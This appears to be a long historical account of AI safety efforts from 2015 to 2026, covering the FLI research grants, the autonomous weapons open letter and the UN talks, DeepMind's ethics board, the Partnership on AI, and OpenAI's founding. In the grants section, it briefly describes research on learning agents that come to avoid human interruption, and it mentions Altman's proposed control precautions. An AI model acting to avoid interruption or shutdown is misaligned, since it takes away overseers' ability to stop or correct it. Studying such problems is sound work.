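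Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, received $200,000 for work on machines that can explain their actions. Her team planned to search records of what a mobile robot had sensed and done to answer a person's questions about why it had acted as it did. The person could then correct it. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, received the same amount to study what he called "unknown unknowns", meaning things a system's designers had not anticipated. His proposed system would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one, and it would ask people for help when its surroundings changed in ways it did not recognise.

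Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to define "meaningful human control" of weapons. Governments had adopted the phrase in talks at the United Nations without defining it, which made it easy to agree on but hard to apply. A soldier who approves each shot has some control over a weapon, but arguably so does a commander who switches it on and lets it pick targets. Roff planned to bring together engineers, lawyers and diplomats to write a definition, and to build a public database of weapons that already had some autonomy. She chose existing weapons because she thought the problem was already pressing.

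The $1.5 million award, the most the call allowed, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Nick Bostrom. In his proposal, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Bostrom argued that rules for powerful technologies have often come after the technologies themselves, as with nuclear fission. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice, so governments and companies would need to start early. He saw danger both from "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments and from the unprecedented capability of the technology itself. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a press report on the awards, quoted this passage. Tegmark was trying to avoid headlines of that kind, and told reporters that the *Terminator* films distracted people from AI's real problems.

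Several winners were close to the people running the competition, so the winners as a group were not a random sample of the AI researchers who had signed the letter. Russell and Francesca Rossi sat on the institute's scientific advisory board and received the two largest project grants. Daniel Dewey, who helped to administer the competition, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky's institute in Berkeley won two grants, and GiveWell disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with the Berkeley institute's director. Some of this was unavoidable in such a small field, and the outside reviews offered some protection.

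### Whether it was the first

The institute called the programme "first-of-its-kind" in its announcement. In the 2015 annual report, Tegmark called it the first global research programme aimed at keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes it more narrowly as the first peer-reviewed grants programme with that aim.

The claim that the programme was the first to fund AI safety research is hard to defend. Donors had supported Yudkowsky's institute for more than a decade, and some of the winners had worked on safety long before they applied. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, for example, had already used his software to check the safety of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. GiveWell made a narrower and more convincing claim, that these were the first grants explicitly meant to draw mainstream academics into AI safety. GiveWell was not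 a neutral judge, because it had helped to create one of the funders, but neither Platzer's earlier work nor the institute's donations came from an open competition of this kind.

### Papers and people

By the end of 2016 the winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), and the grants had paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts another 33 papers in 2017.

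One of the best-known papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), came from Bostrom's grant. A machine that learns by trial and error may lose reward whenever someone interrupts it, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, who worked at DeepMind, described a way to keep interruptions from affecting what the machine learns. At Yudkowsky's institute, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a method for estimating how likely it is that a mathematical statement not yet proved is true. They hoped that a program could use such estimates to judge its own successors, since Gödel's theorem prevented a simple proof that they were reliable.

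Paper counts cannot show how much of this was new work. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers might describe projects as AI safety while carrying on with what they would have done anyway. Its assessment of the 37 awards was mixed:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and they would probably not have happened otherwise.
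- Eight had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.
- Six were policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded.

Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgments because it had not studied the projects in depth. The judgments also came largely from Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy after helping to run the competition. He had reason to judge it favourably, yet he was confident of only a few successes. Lempel thought the results had been worth the money but was less sure they had been worth the time he spent.

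The effect on careers is harder to measure. The smaller grants did not buy much of anyone's time. Katja Grace, who ran a project forecasting AI progress, received $49,310. She wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this and a smaller gift would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy found that the budgets of many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected one graduate student to cost. But the awards gave established academics a reason to spend some time on safety. They also supported newcomers such as Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's main conferences in 2016.

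### How much of the $10 million reached researchers

The institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. Judging by its annual reports, the 37 teams had received about $6 million by the end of 2017, including Open Philanthropy's share. A second round in 2018 gave $2 million to ten researchers working on AGI safety, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

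If the institute paid every first-round award in full and Musk's gift covered the whole second round, about $7.5 million of his money went to researchers in the two rounds. Some of the other $2.5 million may have paid for reviewing proposals and running the programme. The exact figure is uncertain because the annual reports do not separate his money from that of other donors.

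## The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons

Four weeks after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants, it helped to release a second open letter. Unlike the January letter, which had been carefully vague about what might go wrong with AI, this one was about people using AI to kill other people. Its signatories wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons.

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a major AI conference, in Buenos Aires. Russell helped draft it, according to Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), and the institute hosted it and checked the signatures. That April, Russell had told diplomats in Geneva that the prospect of autonomous weapons was already damaging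 the reputation of AI research, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2015) reported.

According to the press release, over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter, along with nearly 1,000 other people. The signatories included Hassabis, Hinton, Horvitz, Musk, Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Etzioni, whose doubts about superintelligence were not relevant to armed drones, also signed.

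A day later, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others had signed. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them (about 15 percent) from researchers. The institute's page showed 34,378 signatures in 2026.

### The argument, premise by premise

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets.

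The letter's first premise was that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) disagreed in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They wrote that existing software could recognise a tank or a radar station but could not tell whether there were civilians nearby. They also argued that if people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs, a machine cannot learn to do so from the same photographs. They thought problems like this might delay the weapons indefinitely.

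This is a good objection to weapons that choose their targets well, but weapons that choose badly are much easier to build. In *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, Walsh (2015) already pointed to a Samsung sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas. He wrote that in automatic mode it could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away.

Eleven years later, people still disagree about whether armies are using fully autonomous weapons. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence that anyone has used such weapons, only AI-assisted ones under human control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that outsiders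 often cannot tell how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

The second premise was that any significant military power could afford to mass-produce autonomous weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, they do not require expensive, hard-to-obtain materials. Walsh wrote that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was "practically on the shelves of hardware stores".

The signatories therefore predicted an arms race. They wrote that if one major military power pushed ahead, others would almost certainly follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", as common as the cheap Soviet rifle. They expected terrorists, dictators and warlords to eventually buy them on the black market. This had not happened by November 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that even activists spoke of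 only a few instances of drones striking targets independently.

The fourth premise was that the weapons would be "ideal" for assassination, for subduing populations and for killing a particular ethnic group. Ganascia and colleagues replied that there was no obvious technical reason why they would suit these tasks better than existing weapons. They may be right about a single assassination, which a sniper or a piloted drone can also carry out. But mass killing usually takes many people, some of whom may refuse, and a machine that needs no operator would let a few people both give the order and carry it out.

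The signatories compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have supported treaties against them. They wrote that AI researchers felt the same and did not want others to "tarnish their field" and cause a public backlash. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chemist can avoid nerve gas and still do almost all of chemistry, while software that helps a delivery drone find a front door could also help an armed one. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who sympathised with a ban, told Gizmodo that it was "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization".

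### What the ban would cover

The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempts defensive weapons. Walsh gave the example of Phalanx, a ship's gun, and wrote, "We have nothing against defensive weapons". But the Korean sentry robot, which can kill people, guards a border, so its owners could call it defensive too.

"Meaningful human control" is harder to define. The signatories offered no definition, and Heather Roff had only just received her grant from the institute to develop one. Roughly, it means that a person understands what a weapon is likely to do in a particular attack and can limit or stop it. A commander who launches a drone without knowing whom it will hit, or when, lacks this control.

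Supervised weapons are a less clear case. Ganascia and colleagues traced the letter's definition of autonomous weapons to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive and complained that the letter's drafters had shortened it. The directive's full definition includes weapons that attack on their own but let an operator override them. An army could say that such a weapon is under human control even if the operator has two seconds to decide whether to stop it, and the letter's wording leaves unclear whether that is enough time.

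### Whether robots could spare civilians

The signatories only briefly mentioned the argument that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives, because they thought the arms race mattered more. Their critics thought the main question was whether autonomous weapons would save lives.

Two days after the announcement, the journalist Evan Ackerman (2015), in *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that nobody could prevent these weapons from existing, so engineers should work on making them ethical. Soldiers follow rules about when they may shoot, and Ackerman thought a robot with ordinary sensors could check many of the conditions, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at someone, or has fired it. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, which would be worth having if they were even 5 percent safer than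 human drivers, and suggested that people may be obliged to develop armed robots if they might reduce casualties. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had been making a more detailed version of this case for years. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, he listed reasons why soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and enjoyment of killing. He argued that a robot would not get angry or have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when unsure who someone was. It might also report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin admitted that the technical problems were "profound", such as recognising people too badly wounded to fight. He called a ban premature, though he did not rule one out, and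 would have preferred a moratorium.

Arkin's argument is about an army that wants to obey the law, but the signatories were worried about people like a warlord who wants to kill everyone in an ethnic group. Such a warlord will not install Arkin's software, or will remove it. Both sides could therefore be right, because the same technology could make one army more careful and also make a massacre easier. Which effect would be larger depends on how far the weapons spread, which neither Ackerman nor Arkin discussed much in these articles.

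The Gizmodo writer, who had signed the letter, answered Ackerman differently. He pointed out that the signatories wanted to ban only weapons beyond meaningful human control, and accused Ackerman of considering only robots that stayed within their ethical programming. He added that future systems might fight one another too quickly for anyone to follow. This is a fear of losing control, which the letter hardly mentions.

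Ackerman also thought no treaty would stop people from building the weapons. The law professor Ian Kerr, in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, replied that whether a ban would work was a separate question from whether the weapons were wrong. He is right that a law against murder is worth having even though people still commit murder. But governments deciding whether to give up a weapon will want to know whether their enemies will keep it.

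In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against these weapons, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" and UN bans virtually useless. Walsh replied with examples of earlier bans. Countries had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty against them. China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before those were banned, yet no army was using them in Syria. Even where countries had broken or ignored a ban, as with chemical weapons, Walsh argued that the stigma had limited the weapons' use. His examples show that a ban can work even after a weapon exists. But armies could do without blinding lasers fairly easily, and they may find autonomous drones much harder to give up.

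### *Slaughterbots* and the 2018 pledge

In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind both signed. The founders asked diplomats to "find a way to protect us from all these dangers". IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reported this as another call for a ban, though The Cipher Brief pointed out that the founders had not asked for one.

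That November the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell's help. In it, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) explains that the institute wanted to show how easily such weapons could reach the wrong people.

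Tegmark had complained about the *Terminator* films two years earlier, so it was a little awkward for his institute to make *Slaughterbots*, a frightening film about killer robots. The drones in *Slaughterbots*, however, have no wishes of their own and kill the people someone has told them to kill. Ganascia and colleagues, who had called the letter's quadcopter example "more fitting for the tabloid press", also disliked the film.

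The 2015 letter had not committed its signatories to anything. On 18 July 2018, at IJCAI in Stockholm, Tegmark announced a pledge whose signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine" and promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Conn, over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. They included Google DeepMind and, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, all three of its founders.

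The organisers no longer relied on the word "offensive". They took "lethal" to mean killing a human, so they excluded systems that only defend against other weapons from the ban. By that definition, Phalanx is still allowed when it shoots at missiles, but the Korean sentry robot in its automatic mode is not.

DeepMind's founders probably found it easy to sign, since they had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when they sold the company to Google. The pledge left other signatories free to do a great deal of military work. A company could build software that picks out people for a drone to attack, as long as a person made the final decision.

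### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

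Supporters of new rules have won large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. *Killer Robots* (2024), by Human Rights Watch, reports the first two votes below, and The Times of Israel reports the third.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Purpose of the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Request a report from the Secretary-General |
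| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold informal consultations in New York |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Call for negotiations on rules |

The third vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. These resolutions are not binding, and the countries that matter most have not moved closer to a treaty. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, but the United States and Israel joined them in opposing the 2026 resolution. China abstained. In 2018, Conn had counted it among 26 countries that favoured some kind of ban. China says it will support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

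The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a treaty within a year that would prohibit some of the weapons and regulate the rest. The United States wanted to spend five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session.

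The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They agreed to drop the word "negotiate" after some delegations objected to it, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But Tegmark complained in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue".

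According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officials think countries should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, so that one government could not stop the rest. The land-mine treaty that Walsh admired was negotiated this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty might still stigmatize autonomous weapons, but it would be less likely to prevent an arms race, since the 2015 signatories had warned that one major military power would be enough to start one.

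## Safety commitments by Google DeepMind and the Partnership on AI

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, before any of the open letters, they reportedly asked for the contract to ban military use of their technology and to create an ethics board to oversee how it was used. In September 2016, DeepMind and five larger companies founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit intended to develop good practice for the industry. In both cases, AI developers offered to limit their own work when no government required it.

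### What Google promised

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014, and reporters put the price between $400 million and $650 million. In *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Hustad counted it as Google's ninth robotics-related acquisition in little more than a year. One of the others, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the US military, so DeepMind's founders had a practical reason to worry about how their work would be used.

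The public learned of the ethics board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, rather than an announcement from Google, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. Hassabis's earlier warning to Musk made the second possibility less far-fetched than it sounded.

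Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed. Tallinn, an early investor in the company, told The Guardian that Google's offer had not been the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in January 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Later accounts describe the promise differently. TIME reported in August 2024 that it covered military and surveillance uses, while Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, described it as covering military and weapons uses. Perrigo said to Hassabis that there had been a signed contract, and Hassabis did not dispute it. Google has not published the text, so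 outsiders cannot tell how long the promise was meant to last or what would happen if Google broke it.

After Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind could enforce the promise only against its own parent company. The founders' real leverage was that they and their researchers might leave, and that leverage would weaken as Google hired more AI researchers of its own.

### The board that met once

DeepMind spent three years saying it would soon explain who was on its ethics board. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* relayed the plan from a magazine profile in 2014. At a Bloomberg conference the next year, DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said, "We will make it public in due course," according to Business Insider's *Google*. When asked why the membership was secret, he said he had raised the same point with Larry Page and completely agreed, but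 that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". He also said Google had only three or four people working on the ethics of AI.

*How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, a profile of DeepMind from early 2016, described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and quoted Hassabis as saying that their names would probably come out "shortly". In January 2017 DeepMind still would not tell The Guardian who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had officially met.

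The board met only once, according to TIME. Press accounts place a meeting at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk as host. If both are right, the board had already held its only meeting by January 2016, when Hassabis told reporters that it was "progressing very well", though he may have expected more meetings. Musk was a strange person to include, since he had objected to Google's control of DeepMind. By the end of 2015 he had also co-founded a rival laboratory, and few companies would keep showing their plans to a competitor.

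Hassabis said the board's purpose for now was to educate its members, because DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about". Bostrom also defended the slow start, telling The Guardian that a board concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. He added that he could not think of another small company that had set up such a check on its buyer.

This defence would be reasonable if the board's only purpose had been to prepare for superintelligence, but Google had also agreed to it as a way of preventing the abuse of DeepMind's technology. Questions such as whether to sell software to an army arise even without superintelligence, and a board that was still learning about AI could not do much about them.

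DeepMind was more open about the panel it appointed in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. It published the reviewers' names, which included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The reviewers were unpaid, could speak publicly, and were to meet four times a year and issue an annual statement. The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over DeepMind's health team.

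### The attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders also wanted a separate legal structure as a stronger safeguard than a board. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years without getting one. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups among the options. The founders reportedly reasoned that no single company should control such powerful AI. Musk had feared the same thing about Google, and now people working for the company shared his concern.

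Google had little reason to agree. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* pointed out that Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make some money from the research. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019. Perrigo writes that building AGI would take huge amounts of computing power, which only a few companies have, and that this gives Google more leverage over Hassabis "than he might like to admit". An independent DeepMind would have had to find another source of money and computers, and any supplier rich enough might have wanted control too.

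Google ended the talks in late April 2021. Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on, although the founders had asked seven years earlier for outsiders to oversee Google. These accounts of the negotiations rely largely on unnamed sources, but TIME also reported that the bid had failed.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team. This created another problem for the 2014 promise, which was about DeepMind's technology, because it became much harder to tell which of Google's AI was DeepMind's.

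### Google's weapons pledge and its removal

By then Google's AI Principles, which applied to the whole company, had taken the board's place. Google published them in response to protests in 2018 by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, nor AI likely to cause "overall harm".

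The principles were public, which was an improvement on a secret contract, but they were weaker in an important way. As journalists have described it, the 2014 promise ruled out a type of customer, while the principles ruled out only certain purposes. Google could therefore sell AI to an army as long as the product was not mainly a weapon. It could also build something that might cause harm if Google itself concluded that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". DeepMind signed the Future of Life Institute's stricter pledge against lethal autonomous weapons the same summer.

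Google put DeepMind's technology into its cloud services, whose customers included the Israeli Ministry of Defense. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using the technology, end military users' access to it, and create a new body to prevent such use in future. TIME reported that three months later Google had done none of these things.

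At a staff meeting that June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Those terms forbid using the products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. But several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did with its cloud, which would make it hard to check whether they were following the terms.

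In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the list of things it would not build, which included weapons. When Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to build AGI, Hassabis said he did not think so. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, so Google needed to work with governments. He also pointed out that anyone could now download capable AI models, and said Google had something close to a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity.

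The argument about dangerous governments is serious, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would accept it for defence against cyberattacks. But it does not explain why Google had to drop its promise about weapons, since the old principles already allowed defensive work for armies. The argument about free models is even weaker, because a military that could get everything it wanted from them would have no need to pay Google. Hassabis also said that the company's principles had not changed. He was right that Google still claimed to weigh benefits against harms, but it had removed the part that ruled out some uses in advance.

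By May 2026 Google had signed an AI deal with the Pentagon, and more than 600 of its employees had signed an open letter opposing the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts. Only Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic went to court to challenge its designation as a "supply chain risk". At DeepMind, members of the Communication Workers Union voted as part of an effort to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned and described how he had tried and failed to prevent the Pentagon deal.

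DeepMind's staff were now asking for roughly what its founders had asked for in 2014, when the founders had more leverage because they had not yet sold the company.

### The Partnership on AI

While his internal board was still learning about the issues, Hassabis was also trying to organise an external board that several computing companies would share. The Partnership on AI seems to have come from this idea, though it was a discussion forum rather than a decision-making board. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, were its interim chairs.

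Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that AI's benefits would depend on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion as well as good algorithms. He promised "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The founding companies said they would study best practices, explain AI to the public and give half the board seats to people from outside the companies. The first outside directors included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

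The Partnership's members endorsed a short list of tenets, such as protecting privacy and making AI reliable. They also agreed to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. The Partnership could publish advice and try to persuade people, but it had no authority to inspect a member's systems, delay a product or impose a fine.

Military AI shows how little the tenets required. Google, Microsoft and Amazon helped found the Partnership and later signed contracts with the Pentagon. These contracts did not obviously break the tenets, because no international convention specifically bans autonomous weapons.

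Apple joined in January 2017, and within a few years the Partnership had around 100 members, including universities, charities and news organisations. Baidu became the first Chinese member in 2018 and left in 2020, as relations between China and the United States worsened. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on some uses of facial recognition, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies that sold the technology.

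The Partnership's more recent work has mostly been written guidance. In 2023 it published recommendations on labelling AI-generated images and video, which OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC supported, and separate recommendations on releasing large AI models safely. Companies can learn from this guidance, especially where good practice has not yet been established, but they do not have to follow it.

### Whether self-regulation kept governments away

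Critics of company ethics boards and industry partnerships say that their main use is to persuade governments not to pass laws. A minister who knows little about AI might hear that leading companies and respected charities are already dealing with it, and move on to something else. Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2023) raised a similar worry about data ethics in Britain. It said the government would "no doubt welcome" others "doing the heavy lifting", and asked whether ministers would also bring in stricter regulation.

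The evidence here does not prove that the companies intended this, and Tallinn's account suggests that DeepMind's founders gave up money to get their board. The Partnership did not stop the European Union from proposing an AI law in 2021 and passing it in 2024. It is also unlikely that governments shelved good rules in 2014 or 2016 because Google had an ethics board. Tallinn called such boards "a partial solution", and there were few alternatives at the time.

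The stronger complaint is that people may have felt reassured by safeguards that were not working. DeepMind's leaders cited their ethics board as a sign that they were trying to "lead the way", but outsiders could not find out whether it met. If they had admitted that the board was not overseeing anything, journalists and politicians would have had more reason to ask who was. In 2026 Hassabis called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies building the most advanced AI.

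## How OpenAI was founded in 2015

In early 2015, Sam Altman called for governments to oversee any company building very advanced AI. Later that year, in emails with Musk, he proposed building AGI before Google could. By December, the two were co-chairs of OpenAI.

Some of these emails came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in chronological order. They are better evidence than anyone's memory a decade later, but they are incomplete, because each side had reason to release whatever helped its case and the founders also settled matters by phone and over dinner.

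### Altman's blog posts

Altman wrote the first of two posts, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), in February. He thought a deadly engineered virus was more certain to happen than a catastrophe caused by superhuman machines, but would probably leave some people alive. He wrote that a machine might get rid of people without hating them, while working on something else, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often meet their targets "in unpredicted ways".

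He was very unsure about timing. He thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. Researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away". He had little patience with people who agreed such a machine would be dangerous but dismissed it as far off.

Most of this was Bostrom's argument in a shorter form. The second post, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places in the first week of March, was more unusual for an investor who thought that governments often over-regulated technology. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He made five proposals:

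- Regulators should look for groups that were training such a system, and companies should periodically show them what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
- Beyond a certain level of capability, developers should have to take precautions, such as working only on computers cut off from any network and having a person approve each round of self-improvement.
- The first superhuman system should have built-in rules against harming humanity. It should detect other such systems but otherwise have no effect on the world.
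- Governments should fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.
- Governments should work out a longer-term plan for how people could live alongside such machines.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third proposal, and he doubted that the second would prevent anything except accidental errors. He distinguished between misuse, such as an attack on air traffic control, and accidents, in which the machine itself behaves unpredictably. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who was also reading grant applications for Open Philanthropy that spring.

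He hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important. He did not explain how a regulator would tell the two groups apart. Anyone who agreed that the first system was so important, and who considered himself one of the good guys, already had a reason to start building it.

### The email of 25 May

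On the evening of 25 May, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

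Altman thought they could hire many of the world's 50 or so best researchers. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit and that the researchers earn about as much as they would at a successful start-up. The project would obey and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

With one premise added from the March post, the argument goes like this:

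1. People will develop AGI whatever anyone does to stop them.
2. What happens with the first such system will be very important.
3. If nobody else acts, Google will probably build it.
4. A laboratory that held the technology on the world's behalf would handle it better than Google.
5. Altman and Musk should therefore start one and try to get there first.

The conclusion depends on when and how people build AGI, but the first step is only about whether it will ever exist. Even if nobody could prevent AGI forever, governments might delay it by ten years or make developers test it more carefully. Altman had argued for roughly this in March. He had also written that a little regulation was unlikely to make American companies lose their lead, so he thought the race left room for some caution.

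Believing the argument can also help make it true. Suppose two laboratories would each spend two extra years on safety if the other did the same. If each is sure the other won't, neither will, and each can point to the other as proof that it had no choice. DeepMind's founders already thought they were the right people to build AGI because they understood the dangers. Altman was now proposing to compete with them for much the same reason, and a third group could have used it to justify competing with OpenAI. The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany was not close, and the Americans finished theirs after Germany had surrendered.

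Altman's best defence is that Google was already working on AGI. If Google was going as fast as it could, one more laboratory might not speed things up much, and a rival might make it harder for Google to control the technology alone. But this defence holds only if the new laboratory would be more careful than Google. Altman expected this because the laboratory would be a nonprofit and would support regulation, but both were promises about an organisation that did not exist yet.

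The second step also has a problem. Being first matters most if there is a hard takeoff that leaves the leader with no serious rivals. But rushing is also most dangerous in a hard takeoff, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

### The plan that Musk agreed to

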